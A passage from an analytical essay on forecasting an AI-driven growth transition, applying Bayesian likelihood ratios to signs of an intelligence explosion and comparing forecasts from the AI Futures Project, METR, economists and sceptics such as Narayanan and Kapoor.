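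| How the signs combine | Joint ratio | From a 3% start | From a 30% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two are really one | 6 | 16% | 72% |
| First two partly overlap | 9 | 22% | 79% |
| All three independent | 18 | 36% | 89% |

A starting probability of 30 percent is hard to justify from the growth record alone. Even if we assume that growth modes last a regular number of doublings, the chance of a transition is 32 percent over a full doubling of the economy, which takes more than two decades. Someone could reach 30 percent by giving a lot of weight to the hyperbolic curve, or by judging that machines are likely to replace most labor soon. In the second case, they would need to avoid counting the evidence for that judgment again among the present signs.

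The starting odds vary along each row of the table, and the treatment of the signs varies down each column. The starting odds matter more in this example, because they change the final odds by a factor of 14, while counting one sign twice changes them by a factor of 3. Two people at 36 and 89 percent may agree about every chart of AI progress. To settle their disagreement, they should discuss why growth changed pace in the past, or whether the past is relevant at all.

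Two people can also reach the same estimate for opposite reasons. Someone who starts at 30 percent but thinks that ordinary productivity growth and calm bond markets outweigh the evidence from AI, for a joint ratio of 0.44, ends up at 16 percent. So does someone who starts at 3 percent and is impressed by that evidence but counts two of the signs as one.

A forecaster who can't choose between the two starting probabilities should average them, which gives 16.5 percent, and then apply the joint ratio of 18, which gives 78 percent. Averaging the two results for independent signs instead gives about 62 percent. This is wrong because the signs were more likely to appear if the starting probability of 30 percent was right, so they are also evidence for it.

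All of these results are too high, because the three signs were chosen because they point toward a transition. Today's ordinary productivity statistics have a ratio of 0.63 for someone who expects automation to raise growth gradually. Including these statistics lowers the 36 percent result to 26 percent and the 16 percent result to about 10 percent.

Evidence about AI research needs a further discount, because an intelligence explosion might not lead to a transition. For the earlier forecaster who began with a 20 percent chance of an explosion, news with a likelihood ratio of 3 for an explosion has a likelihood ratio of only 2.2 for a transition.

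### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now relies almost entirely on present signs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. Once it arrives, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

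The largest single influence on this forecast was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then estimate the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
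| Extend the growth in how much AI helps staff | Staff's own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automated share of research tasks | Anthropic's own count | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of AI ability | AI ability index, with or without staff's estimates | July or December 2027 |
| Adjust the group's main model to fit the 1.7-fold speed-up | METR's report | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data from the same company in the same year, and two rely on staff's own estimates. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be. Omitting any further speed-up from automation would make the simple extrapolations' dates too late, but these extrapolations also assume that no obstacles slow progress.

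The last method keeps only those runs of the model that match the speed-up of 1.7, which treats METR's estimate as settled. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up, so AI's part of it could be as small as 1.2. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A forecaster who believed that figure would reach even odds on a speed-up of at least 1.7 only if METR's report were 24 times as probable with such a speed-up as with a smaller one. If instead the model was wrong, its dates for what comes next deserve less trust. Lifland and colleagues discuss possible errors in the model but reach no firm conclusion.

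The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way, both later and earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's revised model put superintelligence in 2034, because progress had been slower than in the scenario. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they looked for better evidence than time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027.

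Changing a forecast in both directions is a good sign, but a change this large needs enough evidence to justify it. If Lifland had previously given a superhuman researcher a 15 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, raising that to over 50 percent would require a likelihood ratio of almost 6. All the signs in the worked example together provide that much evidence when two of them are merged, and much of it comes from a report whose most important evidence outsiders can't read.

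In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks that the new forecasts are moving in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. The report should change little for people who already believed the companies, but those who had discounted the claims as advertising now have a much better source in independent researchers with access to internal data.

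Other forecasters have moved the same way. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that searches millions of news items for signs of global catastrophe, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it starts to automate AI research. These forecasters all follow the same few laboratories, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano and the AI Futures Project as responding to the same METR report. Their agreement shows how persuasive the evidence is, but it should barely change the views of a reader who has already taken that evidence into account.

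*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a white paper whose contributors, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, are more cautious about the same signs. They consider an explosion possible but far from certain, because scarce computing power, diminishing returns, long training runs or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent it. They think the decisive point comes when AI reaches expert level in research and a developer can run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

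These forecasts are all about AI, and economists asked about growth have given very different answers. In a survey that Open Philanthropy describes, economists expected world income per head to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that the average would stay below 5 percent. About a dozen years of 30 percent growth before 2100 would push the average above 5 percent, so they evidently considered a transition very unlikely. If we treat their uncertainty as a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 1.1 points, the chance of an average above 5 percent is about 0.4 percent. Someone who started from 0.4 percent and accepted all three signs in the worked example as independent would reach only about 7 percent.

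The economists' low starting estimate depends partly on what the survey showed them. It gave them growth rates for the twentieth century but not for earlier periods, didn't describe what AI might do, and didn't ask about unlikely outcomes. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey also predates today's AI. But professional forecasters have raised their expectations for American productivity only a little since 2023, so they still seem to treat the modern growth record as decisive and AI as a reason to adjust their forecasts slightly.

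Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about the signs of an intelligence explosion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how work moved through them.

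On this view, adoption is decisive, and most news from AI laboratories has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since AI could pass every test and still spread slowly. The gap between the growth in coding and the growth in software releases fits this view well. The rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue fits it less well, because it suggests that many customers can adopt AI without first rebuilding their businesses. However, much of that revenue may come from programmers, who can use AI with less reorganization than almost anyone else.
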